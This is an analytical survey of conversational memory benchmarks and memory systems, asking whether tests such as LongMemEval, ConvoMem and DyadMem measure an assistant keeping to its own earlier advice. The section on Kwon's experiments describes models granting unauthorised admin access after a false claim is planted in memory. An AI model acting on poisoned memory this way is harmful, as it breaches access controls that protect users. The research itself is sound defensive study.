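An assistant needs to make at least two statements to contradict itself, but in a LongMemEval item the system under test makes only one, its answer to the final question. The assistant's earlier lines come from Llama 3 70B, from whichever version of ChatGPT a ShareGPT user was talking to, or from the models behind UltraChat. GPT-4o did not recommend Roscioli, so comparing that recommendation with the restaurant GPT-4o would choose would show whether two models agree, not whether GPT-4o keeps to its own advice.

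Comparing answers across questions doesn't help measure consistency either, because each question comes with a separate history. The evaluation in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* also gives each one an isolated memory store. Over a full run, a system answers 500 questions from, in effect, 500 different users, and no answer has to be consistent with an earlier one.

The assistant's lines in the history come from several models in dozens of unrelated sessions. When Wu and colleagues assembled the histories, they avoided sessions that conflicted with the facts behind the question, and in September 2025 they released a cleaned version with the same aim. They had no need to check whether the assistant's opinions were consistent with each other. The assistant could recommend Python in a ShareGPT session and Java in an UltraChat one, and a system asked to be consistent with this history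 would have to choose between them.

One could object that this matters less than it seems. In the prompt for the final answer, Wu and colleagues tell the model that the sessions are "several history chats between you and a user", which presents the assistant's words as the model's own. Products also change models, so someone who has used the same assistant for two years probably has a history that several models wrote. That user may reasonably expect the current model to honour what the earlier ones said, or at least to explain why it disagrees. A supplied history would be well suited to testing whether it does.

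The objection is right about inherited statements, but these differ from the assistant's own. A system that follows every line labelled "assistant" would do well on such a test even if its own opinions changed from day to day. Conversely, a newer model might reject Llama's advice because the advice was bad, and it would be odd to call that inconsistency. A tester has to let the assistant make its own statements before checking whether it stands by them.

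### Changed facts and false premises

The knowledge-update questions reward a system for handling conflicting statements, but the statements are the user's. *SAGE* (2026), which analyses a memory system's errors on LongMemEval, gives typical cases in which the user has reported different numbers at different times. One question concerns how many issues of *National Geographic* the user has finished. The system answered three instead of five because it had retrieved only the older session. Another concerns how many stars the user still needs for gold status at Starbucks. Retrieval ranked the new figure of 120 above the old figure of 125, but the answering model still failed to discard the old one.

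The judge accepts a response that mentions the old value if it gives the new one as the answer. This makes sense for user facts, because the user knows how many magazines they have read and their latest report is normally right. But an assistant's latest opinion isn't right just because it is newer, and a rule that always prefers the newest statement could hide a contradiction.

*MoM* applies this rule explicitly. On knowledge-update questions, its software compares retrieved messages in pairs. If two similar messages from different dates give different values for whatever the question is about, it drops the older one. If the same step were applied to an assistant that recommended Python in March and Java, for no reason, in April, the model would be given only the Java recommendation in May. It could then repeat "Java" and appear consistent with its record.

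Abstention questions test whether a system notices a false premise. In one, the user has mentioned a 10-gallon fish tank and a 20-gallon one, and the question is how many fish are in the 30-gallon tank. The correct response is that the user never mentioned a 30-gallon tank. In another, from Vectorize's published results, the question is how long the user had worked before starting their current job at Google. The system replied that the user worked at NovaTech, not Google, and then calculated four years and nine months of work before the NovaTech job. It got no credit, since the gold answer is that the information is insufficient and the user hasn't started at Google. The mark is arguably harsh, because the system had spotted the error.

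False premises can also be about the assistant. A user might ask "Why did you tell me to avoid Python?" when the assistant had recommended it, and a system that makes up a reason accepts a view it never expressed. LongMemEval doesn't test this. Comparing the two columns of counts above shows that the abstention questions came from the single-session-user (6), multi-session (12), knowledge-update (6) and temporal-reasoning (6) types, and none came from the assistant type. Wu and colleagues also define abstention in terms of information the user did not mention.

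### Scores in 2024 and 2026

When LongMemEval came out in 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the evidence sessions, and 60.6% when given the whole 115,000-token history. Most of its difficulty therefore lay in finding the relevant sessions among the others. Llama 3.1 70B fell further, from 74.4% to 33.4%. When GPT-4o wrote down the relevant information from each session before answering, its scores rose to 92.4% and 64.0%.

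Scores have since risen considerably. *MutMem* reports 91.8% across all 500 questions, and *Cognis* (2026) reports between 86% and 93% on the assistant, multi-session and knowledge-update types. The table gives accuracy by type for five memory systems. The figures for Memobase, Mem0 and Zep come from a comparison in *MemReader* (2026).

| Type | MutMem | Eywa | Memobase | Mem0 | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
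| Single-session-user | 90.6% | 100% | 92.9% | 82.9% | 92.9% |
| Single-session-assistant | 100% | 73.2% | 23.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| Single-session-preference | 73.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| Multi-session | 87.6% | 84.2% | 66.9% | 63.2% | 47.4% |
| Knowledge-update | 93.1% | 96.2% | 89.7% | 66.7% | 74.4% |
| Temporal-reasoning | 96.1% | 87.2% | 75.9% | 72.2% | 54.1% |
| Overall | 91.8% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 66.4% | 63.8% |

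MutMem's overall figure includes its 93.3% on abstention questions, which the other columns either count under the remaining types or do not show. As with LoCoMo, small differences between papers mean little, especially since developers generally report on their own systems. MutMem's retrieval found the evidence every time, which is unusual. Cognis found it for 96% of assistant questions and only 68% of multi-session ones. An independent reproduction of the MutMem result would be useful.

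The assistant row varies more than any other, from 23% to 100%, but has little effect on the totals. Mem0 answered 15 of the 56 assistant questions correctly and Zep answered 42, yet Mem0 has the higher overall score. Memobase's total would rise from 72.4% to 81.0% if it answered all 56 correctly. Someone choosing a memory system by its total could easily pick one that fails most questions about what the assistant said. Systems that store mainly facts about the user are likely to have this weakness.

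Gulaya (2026) notes in *Beyond Recall* that four commercial memory systems report accuracies of roughly 70% to 93% on LoCoMo, LongMemEval and similar tests. He argues that optimising recall further leaves something more fundamental unmeasured, namely how well a system captures the way a particular user reasons. This complaint is reasonable, but it too concerns the user rather than the assistant's own consistency.

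### Why use a supplied history at all?

The history is fixed mainly to make systems comparable. Every system gets the same sessions and questions, so a difference in score has to come from the system, or from the answering model and judge that the tester chose. If each assistant wrote its own side of the history, a talkative one would have more to remember than a terse one, and one that declined to pick a restaurant would have no recommendation to recall.

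Answers are also easy to check. Annotators marked which messages contain the evidence, so a tester can see whether a failure happened in storage, in retrieval or in the final answer. *Eywa* sorts its 59 errors this way. In 27 cases the system hadn't retrieved the fact, in 12 it had lost the fact before the final context, and in another 12 it had never stored it. Seven required combining several memories, and only one was a failure to use evidence the model had been given. This breakdown is useful to developers, and it would be much harder to produce if each system had a different history. Building LongMemEval took about 400 hours of human work, and with separate histories some of that work would have to be repeated for every new assistant.

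A model tends to repeat its opinions even without memory, so it could sometimes guess its own earlier recommendation, but it is less likely to guess another model's. Using another model's words therefore makes the assistant questions a better test of memory.

In one study in August 2024, Wu and colleagues had annotators type the user's messages into ChatGPT and Coze, another commercial assistant, and ask the test question in a new session. The products presumably wrote their own replies, so these histories, unlike the others, contained the system's own words. The study had to be much smaller, with 97 questions and only three to six sessions of history for each, and it took about 150 hours. ChatGPT running on GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when GPT-4o read the full history. The study left out the questions about the assistant's words, which would have needed new gold answers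 anyway, since ChatGPT might never have mentioned Roscioli.

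## What newer benchmarks ask about the assistant

Some of the memory benchmarks released since LongMemEval focus more on the assistant, but they reward different behaviors that are easy to confuse. Suppose an assistant recommended Python over Java in March, and the user told it to put its verdict first from then on. In April, with nothing else changed, the assistant could report that it recommended Python, put its verdict first, and recommend Python again. Reporting the recommendation requires recalling its own words, and putting the verdict first requires following the user's instruction. Only recommending Python again shows the assistant keeping to its own position.

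### More questions about what the assistant recommended

*Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) contains 75,336 questions, of which 12,745 (17%) are in a category called "assistant facts". In one example, the assistant recommends that a user's team track issues with Linear because it is much faster than Jira. The test question is "What project management tool did you recommend for my team?" and the gold answer is "Linear". This is the same kind of question as LongMemEval's about the restaurant in Rome, and a system that now recommends Jira could still answer it correctly.

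The larger number of questions does make the recall score more precise. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points with LongMemEval's 56 assistant questions, and under one point with 12,745. Pakhomov and colleagues also improve the measurement of recall by generating the irrelevant conversations in the same way as those containing the evidence, so that a system can't find the evidence by its style.

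ConvoMem includes requests for a fresh recommendation, but classes them under "preferences". In one example, the user has said how much they enjoy React, a tool for building web interfaces, and later asks "What framework would you recommend for building a dashboard?" Only React-based recommendations get credit. If the assistant had argued for a rival framework in an earlier session, it would have to drop that view to be marked correct. As with LongMemEval's preference questions, the score depends only on the user's preference.

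Pakhomov and colleagues say the assistant category tests whether the AI can remember "what it said". But the assistant's lines come from a mixture of models, mainly from the Gemini and GPT-4 families, which the software picked at random at each generation step. A system under test is therefore mostly, and often entirely, recalling what other models said.

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, which has longer histories. According to *SelfMem* (2026), a paper on a memory system, BEAM consists of 100 conversations and 2,000 questions, with histories of 100,000, 500,000 or a million tokens. *MemStrata* (2026), another such paper, counts ten question types. *SelfMem* names information extraction, temporal reasoning, multi-session reasoning and event ordering, which describe the system's task without specifying whose statements it has to remember.

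*Beyond a Million Tokens* writes the score for one question as

s = μ_m(x, y, ŷ), where ŷ = π(x; T).

Here x is the question, y the gold answer, T the conversation so far, ŷ the response and μ_m the scoring function for memory ability m. The letter π stands for both the agent that took part in the conversation and the system that answers, but in practice these can differ because the conversations are fixed. *SelfMem* answered the questions with GPT-5.4-nano and *MemStrata* with a Qwen model, and the two models can't both have written the agent's lines. As with LoCoMo, the scoring function doesn't compare a response with the system's other responses.

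### Memory of how to work with one user

In *DyadMem*, a benchmark paper dated 5 October 2026, Tao, Zhong and colleagues concentrate on the rules a user sets. They point out that two assistants serving the same person may need to behave differently, because each has its own history with that person. One may have learned to lead with the verdict and the other to write everything out in full. Tao and colleagues call the record of such lessons User-conditioned Relational Agent Memory. They mark LoCoMo and LongMemEval as having none of it, presumably because remembering a fact such as a restaurant's name doesn't tell an assistant how to behave towards its user.

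DyadMem has 61,210 questions and 3,065 episodes, each with about 17 sessions between one user and one assistant. About half of the questions concern the assistant's side. Language models wrote the dialogues. Nine annotators reviewed the dialogues and their memory labels, and rejected 935 of the original 4,000 episodes. The labels divide memories into six types. Most of the examples below come from an episode about a user with a seafood allergy, but the `agent_method` example comes from the annotation rules.

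| Type | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `user_profile` | The user's lasting traits, preferences and constraints | Shellfish has caused the user's bigger reactions |
| `fact` | Stable information about the world that the user supplied | The conference is in Berlin |
| `episodic` | Events in a session, including advice the assistant gave | The assistant advised against treating a seafood restaurant as safe |
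| `agent_identity` | The assistant's role and the limits on its behaviour | Lead with the answer on allergy questions |
| `agent_method` | A procedure for the assistant to reuse | Check the logs first, then the configuration |
| `agent_knowledge` | A lesson from experience with this user | A kind of food that keeps failing the safety checks deserves no more chances |

Tao and colleagues tested 16 open-weight and four proprietary models. When they supplied the memories that support each answer, the open-weight models averaged 90.6% and the proprietary models 91.2%. When each model had to build its own memory bank session by session and answer from up to 16 retrieved entries, the averages fell to 47.7% and 57.4%, respectively.

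On average, the open-weight models captured 15% of the memories in the annotated record in their memory banks, and the proprietary models captured 18%. When the models were given the correct bank and asked to update it, most of their deletions were wrong, with average error rates of 84% for the open-weight models and 78% for the proprietary ones. The final score also depends on how often a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured more memories than any other model but scored only 42%, largely because it declined to answer 42% of the questions.

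Models scored higher on questions about the assistant's side than on those about the user's (55% versus 40% for open-weight models, 64% versus 51% for proprietary ones). Tao and colleagues conclude that evidence about the user is harder to use reliably, because the models captured and retrieved both kinds about equally well. Another possibility is that sensible rules for an assistant are easier to guess than facts about a stranger. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, a quarter of the answers that the judge accepted had no support in the retrieved memories. A run without memory would show how much guessing contributes, but its row in the results table is blank.

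### What DyadMem means by identity

The label `agent_identity` covers the user's standing instructions to the assistant rather than the assistant's descriptions of itself. The annotation rules define it by the question "What did the user explicitly require the agent to always/never do?" In the allergy episode, the user says "lead with the answer like that from now on", which counts as such an instruction. If the assistant had volunteered that it is fairly blunt about first drafts, the remark would not qualify, because the user never required it. The annotation rules also exclude the assistant's speculation, its attempts to match the user's mood, and acknowledgements such as "noted".

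The rules also allow some of the assistant's other statements to be stored. Advice on the user's current problem counts as `episodic`, so a recommendation of Python would probably go there. The allergy episode also has an `episodic` entry for a commitment the assistant made, its agreement to give a yes or no first. However, models are worst at capturing this type, with an average F1 of 16%, compared with about 50% for `agent_identity`. (F1 combines precision and recall as in LoCoMo's scoring, but here it is applied to memory entries instead of words.) A model that builds its own memory bank is therefore much more likely to keep the user's rules than the assistant's advice.

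`agent_knowledge` comes closest to covering the assistant's own views, and it can rest on the assistant's statements. But it is limited to lessons from repeated experience, so it would not include a one-off judgement about programming languages. If a newer entry supersedes an older one, the annotated bank drops the older entry, and the questions rely only on what is still valid at the end. If the assistant reversed a lesson for no reason and the annotation treated this as an update, the newer lesson would be the correct answer, much as the newest value is for LongMemEval's questions about changed user facts.

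Such unexplained reversals should be rare in DyadMem, because the models that wrote the dialogues were instructed to keep a character's later behaviour compatible with earlier decisions and promises unless the plot overturns them and explains why. Like the editing of LoCoMo, this removes the behaviour that a consistency test is meant to detect.

The questions are in the third person, as if an outside evaluator were asking about the record. One asks what rule the assistant should currently use for buffet-style events. The answer is that it should not assume a holiday buffet is edible and should be stricter about it than about a hotel breakfast. A model can answer correctly by finding the relevant entries, without having to respond to a user who has just received a party invitation.

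DyadMem therefore tests whether a model knows the user's rules, not whether it obeys them, and the macaron case showed that knowing a constraint does little to guarantee that a model acts on it. Another rule in the same episode is that the assistant should, if possible, give its verdict on a menu within the first three words. A model could take thirty words to reach the point when explaining this rule, and the judge would presumably accept the answer, since it checks only whether the answer agrees in meaning with the reference.

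### LoCoMo-Plus and the user's goals

LoCoMo-Plus tests whether a reply respects something from earlier in the conversation. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is preparing for an important exam and wants to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks, "Should I start watching that new TV series everyone is talking about?" The question doesn't mention the exam, and either yes or no would be reasonable without that context, but a good reply takes the exam into account.

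Since many replies would do, there is no single gold answer. The earlier conversation instead sets a constraint c, and the set of acceptable replies is

A_c = {a | a is consistent with c}.

This would be a good scoring rule for an assistant's own positions. If c were the assistant's recommendation of Python, A_c could include both a reworded recommendation of Python and a recommendation of Java that explains what had changed. The formula does not require c to concern the user, and the history in the formal definition contains the assistant's turns as well as the user's.

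In the dataset, however, the constraint always belongs to a user or to one of LoCoMo's two speakers. A language model first writes a short dialogue that hints at a participant's state, goal, preference or value, and people keep only the hints worth remembering. A model then writes a later question that depends on the hint but shares little wording with it. The team filters out pairs that are too similar, has people check the rest, and inserts each remaining pair into a LoCoMo conversation. An assistant's earlier advice cannot constrain the reply. An assistant that praised the TV series before it learned of the exam could now advise against it and rightly get full credit. It would get the same credit if it had already known about the exam when it praised the series.

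Scores on LoCoMo-Plus are low. The best system tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 26.1%, compared with 71.8% on the original LoCoMo questions. GPT-4o scored 21.1% when given the full conversation, and 17.2% and 15.8% with the memory systems A-Mem and Mem0. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, the gap is consistent with the results of the paired tests by Feng and colleagues.

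### A character's principles

In MemReal-Bench, a system can lose marks for contradicting its own side of the history. The benchmark comes from *We Are What We Remember*, a study of long-running character dialogue, and the tested model plays a character in an ongoing story. Each of the 310 situated probes is a natural remark from the user, and the reply has to reflect a particular memory that the user hasn't asked about.

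Of these probes, 143 concern past facts and events, 33 the rules of the story's world, and 35 the user's preferences. Another 47 concern the relationship between the character and the user, including commitments, and 52 concern the character's established principles, dispositions or patterns of behaviour. Suppose a character has said that she never flatters her friends, and the user asks what she thinks of their obviously bad haircut. Praising it would contradict her principle, and the judge model is instructed to fail a reply that contradicts the target memory.

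The following results all use DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the replies. MindMem is the study's own system.

| Memory available to the model | All 310 probes | Relationship (47) | Character's principles (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 6.4% | 15.4% |
| Mem0 | 29.0% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| SimpleMem | 33.9% | 23.4% | 44.2% |
| A-Mem | 34.8% | 27.7% | 48.1% |
| MindMem | 59.0% | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| The target memory itself | 50.7% | 42.6% | 61.5% |

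The model failed 20 of the 52 probes even with the relevant principle in its context, so better storage alone would not have helped in those cases. It answered 96.7% of direct questions correctly when the testers supplied the target memories. Those questions cover only facts and the rules of the story's world, so they don't show how well the model could have stated the principles it failed to follow.

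These failures may not all be inconsistency. The judge also fails generic replies, so a character who politely changes the subject of the haircut would score the same as one who gushes. The judge agreed with human annotators on 80% of the 60 situated replies they checked, so it may make a fair number of mistakes. With only 52 probes on principles, a difference of five or ten points between systems could easily be chance.

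Without memory, replies followed the principle in eight of 52 probes (15.4%), either by luck or because the model would have behaved that way anyway. That rate is low enough that most successes with memory probably depend on the memory. An assistant's everyday opinions would presumably have a much higher baseline, as the repeated film choices did.

The principles belong to an assigned character, though, and the history is synthetic. A language model composed the dialogues from patterns in a month of real conversations between users and characters. The model under test is given a history in which its character has held a principle for weeks, and it has to act accordingly. As with any supplied history, the position is still one the model was given.

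### The four questions applied to the newer benchmarks

| Benchmark | Who speaks in the history | Who wrote the assistant's lines | Whose facts the questions concern | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoMem | User and assistant | Several models, mainly Gemini and GPT-4 | Mostly the user's; 17% concern the assistant's statements | Reporting the statement, or advice that suits the user |
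| BEAM | User and assistant | Fixed in advance, the same for every system | Sorted by memory ability, not by speaker | Agreement with a gold answer or rubric |
| DyadMem | User and assistant | Language models, with human review | Half the user's, half how the assistant should work | Stating the memory or rule correctly |
| LoCoMo-Plus | Two characters | No assistant; models wrote both characters | A user's or speaker's state, goal or value | A reply that respects the constraint |
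| MemReal-Bench | Users and characters, in pairs and groups | A language model | User, story world, relationship and character | A reply that acts on the target memory |

MemReal-Bench comes closest to penalising self-contradiction, but only 99 of its 310 probes concern the character's principles or the relationship. LoCoMo-Plus has a suitable scoring rule but applies it to other people's goals. In ConvoMem and DyadMem, an assistant can get full credit for describing a position or rule that it would not follow. A tester could combine these designs by using an assistant's own recommendation as the constraint and later asking for advice without mentioning the recommendation. The assistant would first have to make that recommendation itself.

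Other recent benchmarks mostly test knowledge of either the user or the work. Tao and colleagues group ConvoMem with PersonaMem and Memora as benchmarks of changing profiles, preferences and outdated information, and observe that the memories in them mainly describe the user. LongMemEval-V2, a 2026 successor to LongMemEval with the same lead author, covers the knowledge of workflows and tasks that an experienced colleague picks up. Knowing how a company files its expenses would make an agent more useful, but it doesn't require the agent to remember anything it has said.

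## What memory systems record of the assistant's own words

An assistant that recommends Python in March can use that recommendation in April only if the memory software saved it. Many systems save mainly facts about the user, so the assistant's opinions and promises can't be retrieved later. Systems that do save them can repeat a stored mistake in every later session.

### How a conversation becomes a stored entry

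A memory system may give a language model the whole conversation or only the user's messages, along with instructions that determine what the model extracts. When Wu and colleagues built memory systems to run on LongMemEval, they had Llama 3.1 8B extract facts from the user's messages alone. They prompted it to extract "personal information, life events, experience, and preferences related to the user". The assistant's opinions would not fit that description even if the model could see them.

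The system may then merge new entries with similar ones or overwrite the old ones, as when "lives in Leeds" replaces "lives in York". It can also keep the original messages next to the extracted facts. Wu and colleagues compared nine designs from 2024 and earlier, and only three (LD-Agent, ChatGPT and Coze) kept the compressed version alone.

### One exchange in three designs

Suppose a user writes in March that she teaches chemistry and asks which programming language to learn first. The assistant replies that it would probably start with Python and promises to end its future programming answers with a short exercise. Her message contains a user fact, and the assistant's reply contains an opinion and a promise.

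| Design | She teaches chemistry | "Probably Python" | The promised exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Kept | Kept word for word | Kept word for word |
| Retrieved excerpts | Kept, if the search finds this exchange | Kept, if the search finds this exchange | Kept, but later requests may not resemble this exchange |
| Extracted user facts | Kept as a short sentence | Lost | Lost |

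Full transcripts preserve everything as long as the history fits into the model's context, but a heavy user's history becomes difficult to fit. The longer version of LongMemEval has about 1.5 million tokens of history per question.

When a system retrieves excerpts, the assistant's words can be stored but still hard to find. Wu and colleagues store whole rounds, each a user message and the assistant's response, but index only the user's message. If she asks in April which language to start with, her question closely matches the one from March, so the system retrieves that round, including the recommendation. If she asks how to write a loop, the match is weaker, because her March message didn't mention loops and the word "Python" appeared only in the assistant's reply, which isn't indexed. The system is therefore less likely to retrieve the promise when it applies than it is to retrieve the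 recommendation. Adding extracted facts to the index raised the share of evidence found among the top five results from 58% to 64%, but those facts also come from the user's messages.

A system that stores extracted user facts records that the user teaches chemistry and wants to learn to program. If she answers "Good, I'll learn Python", it may also record that she is learning Python. In April, the assistant then retrieves its own earlier recommendation as the user's plan, and if it recommends Python again, it may only be agreeing with her.

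Wu and colleagues found that replacing the original text with summaries or facts lowered accuracy overall, although facts helped with questions that combine several sessions. They attribute the drop to lost information. That probably includes the assistant's replies, since a list of facts about the user doesn't show what the assistant recommended.

An assistant's promises may need to be stored separately from its retrievable memories. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, distinguishes such memories from other lasting records, including ledgers of open commitments. Software could check such a ledger before every programming answer, whatever the user had asked. The survey finds that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it.

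### What ChatGPT and Claude keep

In their August 2024 trial of ChatGPT and Coze, Wu and colleagues left out the questions about the assistant's words because neither product remembered anything the assistant had said. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, which introduced the feature, illustrates it with facts about a user who teaches kindergarten, has 25 students and prefers 50-minute lessons. In the trial, ChatGPT generally saved facts like these as soon as the user mentioned them, but often altered them later while compressing the history.

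The products and their memories have changed since then. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings. One uses saved memories, which are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. The other lets ChatGPT use information from past chats, though it doesn't remember every detail. Past chats include ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages, so the current version may be able to recall some of its own advice.

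OpenAI's stated aims for good memory are to carry forward what the user has said, follow the user's preferences and stay current as time passes. They do not include keeping to the assistant's own earlier advice. Scores on all three aims have risen. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI measured a rise in factual recall from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and in adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%.

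An early version of Claude's memory searched the raw text of past chats and stored no summaries, according to an account relayed in Willison's *Claude Memory*. Anthropic later added a single memory summary that users could view and edit. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?*, Claude now saves individual topics during the chat, either on its own or when the user says "remember this". Anthropic gives the example of a user's deadline that has moved.

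Claude can still search past chats, so the Python recommendation could reach an April session even if no saved topic mentions it. If a user turns memory off for one chat, Claude saves nothing from it to memory, but Anthropic notes that Claude can still find that chat later by searching. A tester who turns memory off in March therefore can't be sure that the April session starts without the March text.

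### Tentative remarks stored as facts

Saving more of what the assistant said does not always help. When an assistant says it would "probably" start with Python, a summary could easily turn this into "Python is the best first language". Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how much difference such wording makes.

In the main experiment, a model decides whether to grant Alice's requests for access to resources. Her real clearance is "viewer", the lowest of four levels, but the model's memory contains a claim that she is an admin. The model can grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it cannot tell what her clearance is. Kwon changed the wording of the claim and counted the unauthorised grants among 72 requests for each wording.

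| Wording of the false claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, citing a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

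The 81% figure recurs because it depends on the mix of requests, so it doesn't represent five separate measurements. The models' responses depended on how certain the sentence sounded and mostly not on where it came from. Attributing the claim to a user lowered the rate substantially only for Haiku, to 47%. "Reportedly" had almost no effect. Newer models may be more careful, since GPT-5.4 granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, including "reportedly".

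It is less clear how often memory software removes the doubt. Kwon gave Mem0 and another memory product, LangMem, five versions of the claim, and both products turned all five into flat statements. For example, when a user complained about a broken coffee machine and then mentioned in passing that "Alice made admin last Friday", Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." The products dropped the speaker and the casual setting, but none of the five versions contained an explicit hedge such as "probably" or "I heard". A smaller test of Zep used hedged claims about 12 people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of the 12 cases. The "probably" in the Python reply might therefore survive in only some products.

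Those claims all came from users, but another of Kwon's experiments is closer to an assistant relying on its own past words. The model reads "You concluded the answer is", followed by a wrong number, but can't see the working behind it. The five models repeated the wrong number in 50% to 100% of 16 cases. When the text instead called the number an earlier note that nobody had verified, they repeated it in 0% to 81%. The second wording both adds doubt and removes the "you", so we can't tell from this comparison whether models trust a conclusion more because it is supposedly their own.

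A statement can also become outdated after it is stored. Kwon wrote sessions in which Alice really had become an admin and later lost the role. When the same session mentioned the change, Mem0 and LangMem updated their entries and the model granted none of 16 requests. When the session didn't mention it, the old entry stayed and the model granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. An assistant's advice can similarly become outdated, for example if the assistant recommended a programming library that has since been abandoned.

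Better extraction instructions help somewhat. Kwon compared a plain extraction prompt with one that also required the software to keep any hedge or attribution. With the second prompt, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, and the model still acted on statements that users had good reason to be confident about. Letting the model check a reliable staff directory eliminated wrong grants in the three models tested, but there is rarely a comparable source for checking an assistant's opinions.

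### Errors that survive rewriting

Some systems rewrite their whole memory at every step. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, study agents that carry out household and school-science tasks in text simulations. The agent's memory is a short summary, and the update is

p_t = f_θ(g, p_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where p_t is the new summary, g the current subtask, p_{t−1} the previous summary, a_{t−1} the last action and o_t the latest observation. The function f_θ is a language model. Because each summary is an input to the next, a false claim can be copied forward many times. Choi and colleagues call this self-consistency bias, and they point out that agreement between successive summaries doesn't make them correct.

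In the traced example, the summary places the agent in the bathroom and says that a metal pot contains an unknown substance. The new observation shows a kitchen and an empty pot. The update corrects the room but keeps the claim about the pot, which stays in the summary through several more observations of an empty pot. The claim eventually becomes vague and disappears, but the summary never records that the pot is empty. The corrected location also becomes wrong again.

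This is a single run that Choi and colleagues picked afterwards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Their main experiment compares four extra training objectives for the model that writes the summaries. The best objective trains the model to predict a signal of progress on the task. With Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the average score on unfamiliar science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. After further reinforcement learning, the scores were 42.1 without the objective and 50.5 with it. However, the model uses the same parameters to write the summary and choose the actions, and nobody counted the false claims, so Choi and colleagues don't conclude that the memories became more accurate.

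### Checking an entry before saving it

Another approach is to keep false entries out of the store. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) prompts a model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the available text supports a proposed entry. It saves the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7.

The test used conversations from LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat, with errors planted by changing one detail, such as saying that a speaker had moved from Germany instead of Sweden. It also used a synthetic set of short, unambiguous texts written for the purpose. Half of the proposed entries in each set were wrong.

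| Test set | Wrong entries among those saved | Correct entries saved |
|---|---|---|
| Based on LoCoMo | 34.1% | 58% |
| Based on Multi-Session Chat | 36.7% | 93% |
| Synthetic | 1.2% | 100% |

The conversational sets are small, with 50 and 41 pairs of entries, but their results are probably more realistic than the synthetic set's. About a third of what the software saved was still wrong, and on the LoCoMo set it discarded 42% of the correct entries. In a consistency test, some of the discarded entries could be the assistant's real positions.

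The check tests whether an entry is supported, so a false entry can still pass. If the assistant gave bad advice in March, an entry recording that advice would pass, and it should, because the store is meant to record what the assistant actually said. In the conversational tests, the software compares a proposed entry with what is already in memory, and Zhang and Li had put the correct facts there beforehand. If the error had been stored first, the same check would presumably have favoured it and rejected the correction.

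### What this means for measuring consistency

If a memory system stores nothing that the assistant said, it cannot carry the assistant's position from one session to the next. Comparing sessions with and without memory would then measure how user facts influence the assistant's opinions, not whether the assistant stays consistent with its earlier statements.

If the store holds the recommendation, more agreement with it is not necessarily better, because the assistant may be repeating a guess it now treats as fact, or advice that was wrong from the start. A tester can detect this by including some cases in which the March answer was wrong and the April message contains good evidence against it, and counting a repeated answer in those cases as a failure.

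The tester also needs a copy of the memory store after the first session and the text the model received in the second. Both are easy to log with research software, but commercial products give a more limited view. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* describes a memory summary in which users can review what ChatGPT remembers, but that summary does not record what the model received before a particular reply.

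## Testing whether self-descriptions stay the same

Suppose an assistant writes in March, "I'm fairly blunt about first drafts", and in April, "I always begin with gentle encouragement." A benchmark that tests only recall of user facts would not compare these statements. Chatbot researchers have scored similar pairs for years, mainly to keep chatbots from contradicting the characters they play. The same methods could compare statements from different sessions, but most published tests of self-description either cover only one conversation or put the description in the model's prompt.

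### Labelling pairs of statements

The usual method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier labels whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied it to chatbots. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot answers "i'm a lawyer" when asked about its job and "i'm a doctor" when asked again in slightly different words.

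Welleck and colleagues' dataset has 310,110 training pairs taken from PersonaChat, the source of the personas in Multi-Session Chat. Crowdworkers reduced each persona sentence to three parts, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). Two sentences with the same three parts count as implying each other. The researchers created contradictions by changing one part, for example pairing a sentence about being short with one about being tall, or a sentence about having three sisters with one about having four.

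Welleck and colleagues count two lines as contradictory if the same persona is unlikely to say both, even when they don't strictly conflict, such as being a lawyer and being a doctor. This makes the labels somewhat subjective. When three people checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, at least two of them agreed with the label for only 12,376 (75%). An assistant's remarks about its character are probably harder to label than statements about jobs and sisters, since an assistant could be blunt about first drafts and still encourage beginners.

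*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset of whole conversations in which the last line may contradict something the same speaker said earlier. In one, a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and then, when asked how many kids it has, replies that it doesn't have any yet. People wrote most of the contradictions on purpose, but a separate test set contains ones that chatbots made themselves.

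Nie and colleagues compared two ways of using a classifier. One gives it the entire conversation. The other pairs the last line u_n with each earlier line u_i by the same speaker and keeps the highest contradiction score:

score = max f(u_i, u_n), over all earlier lines u_i by that speaker.

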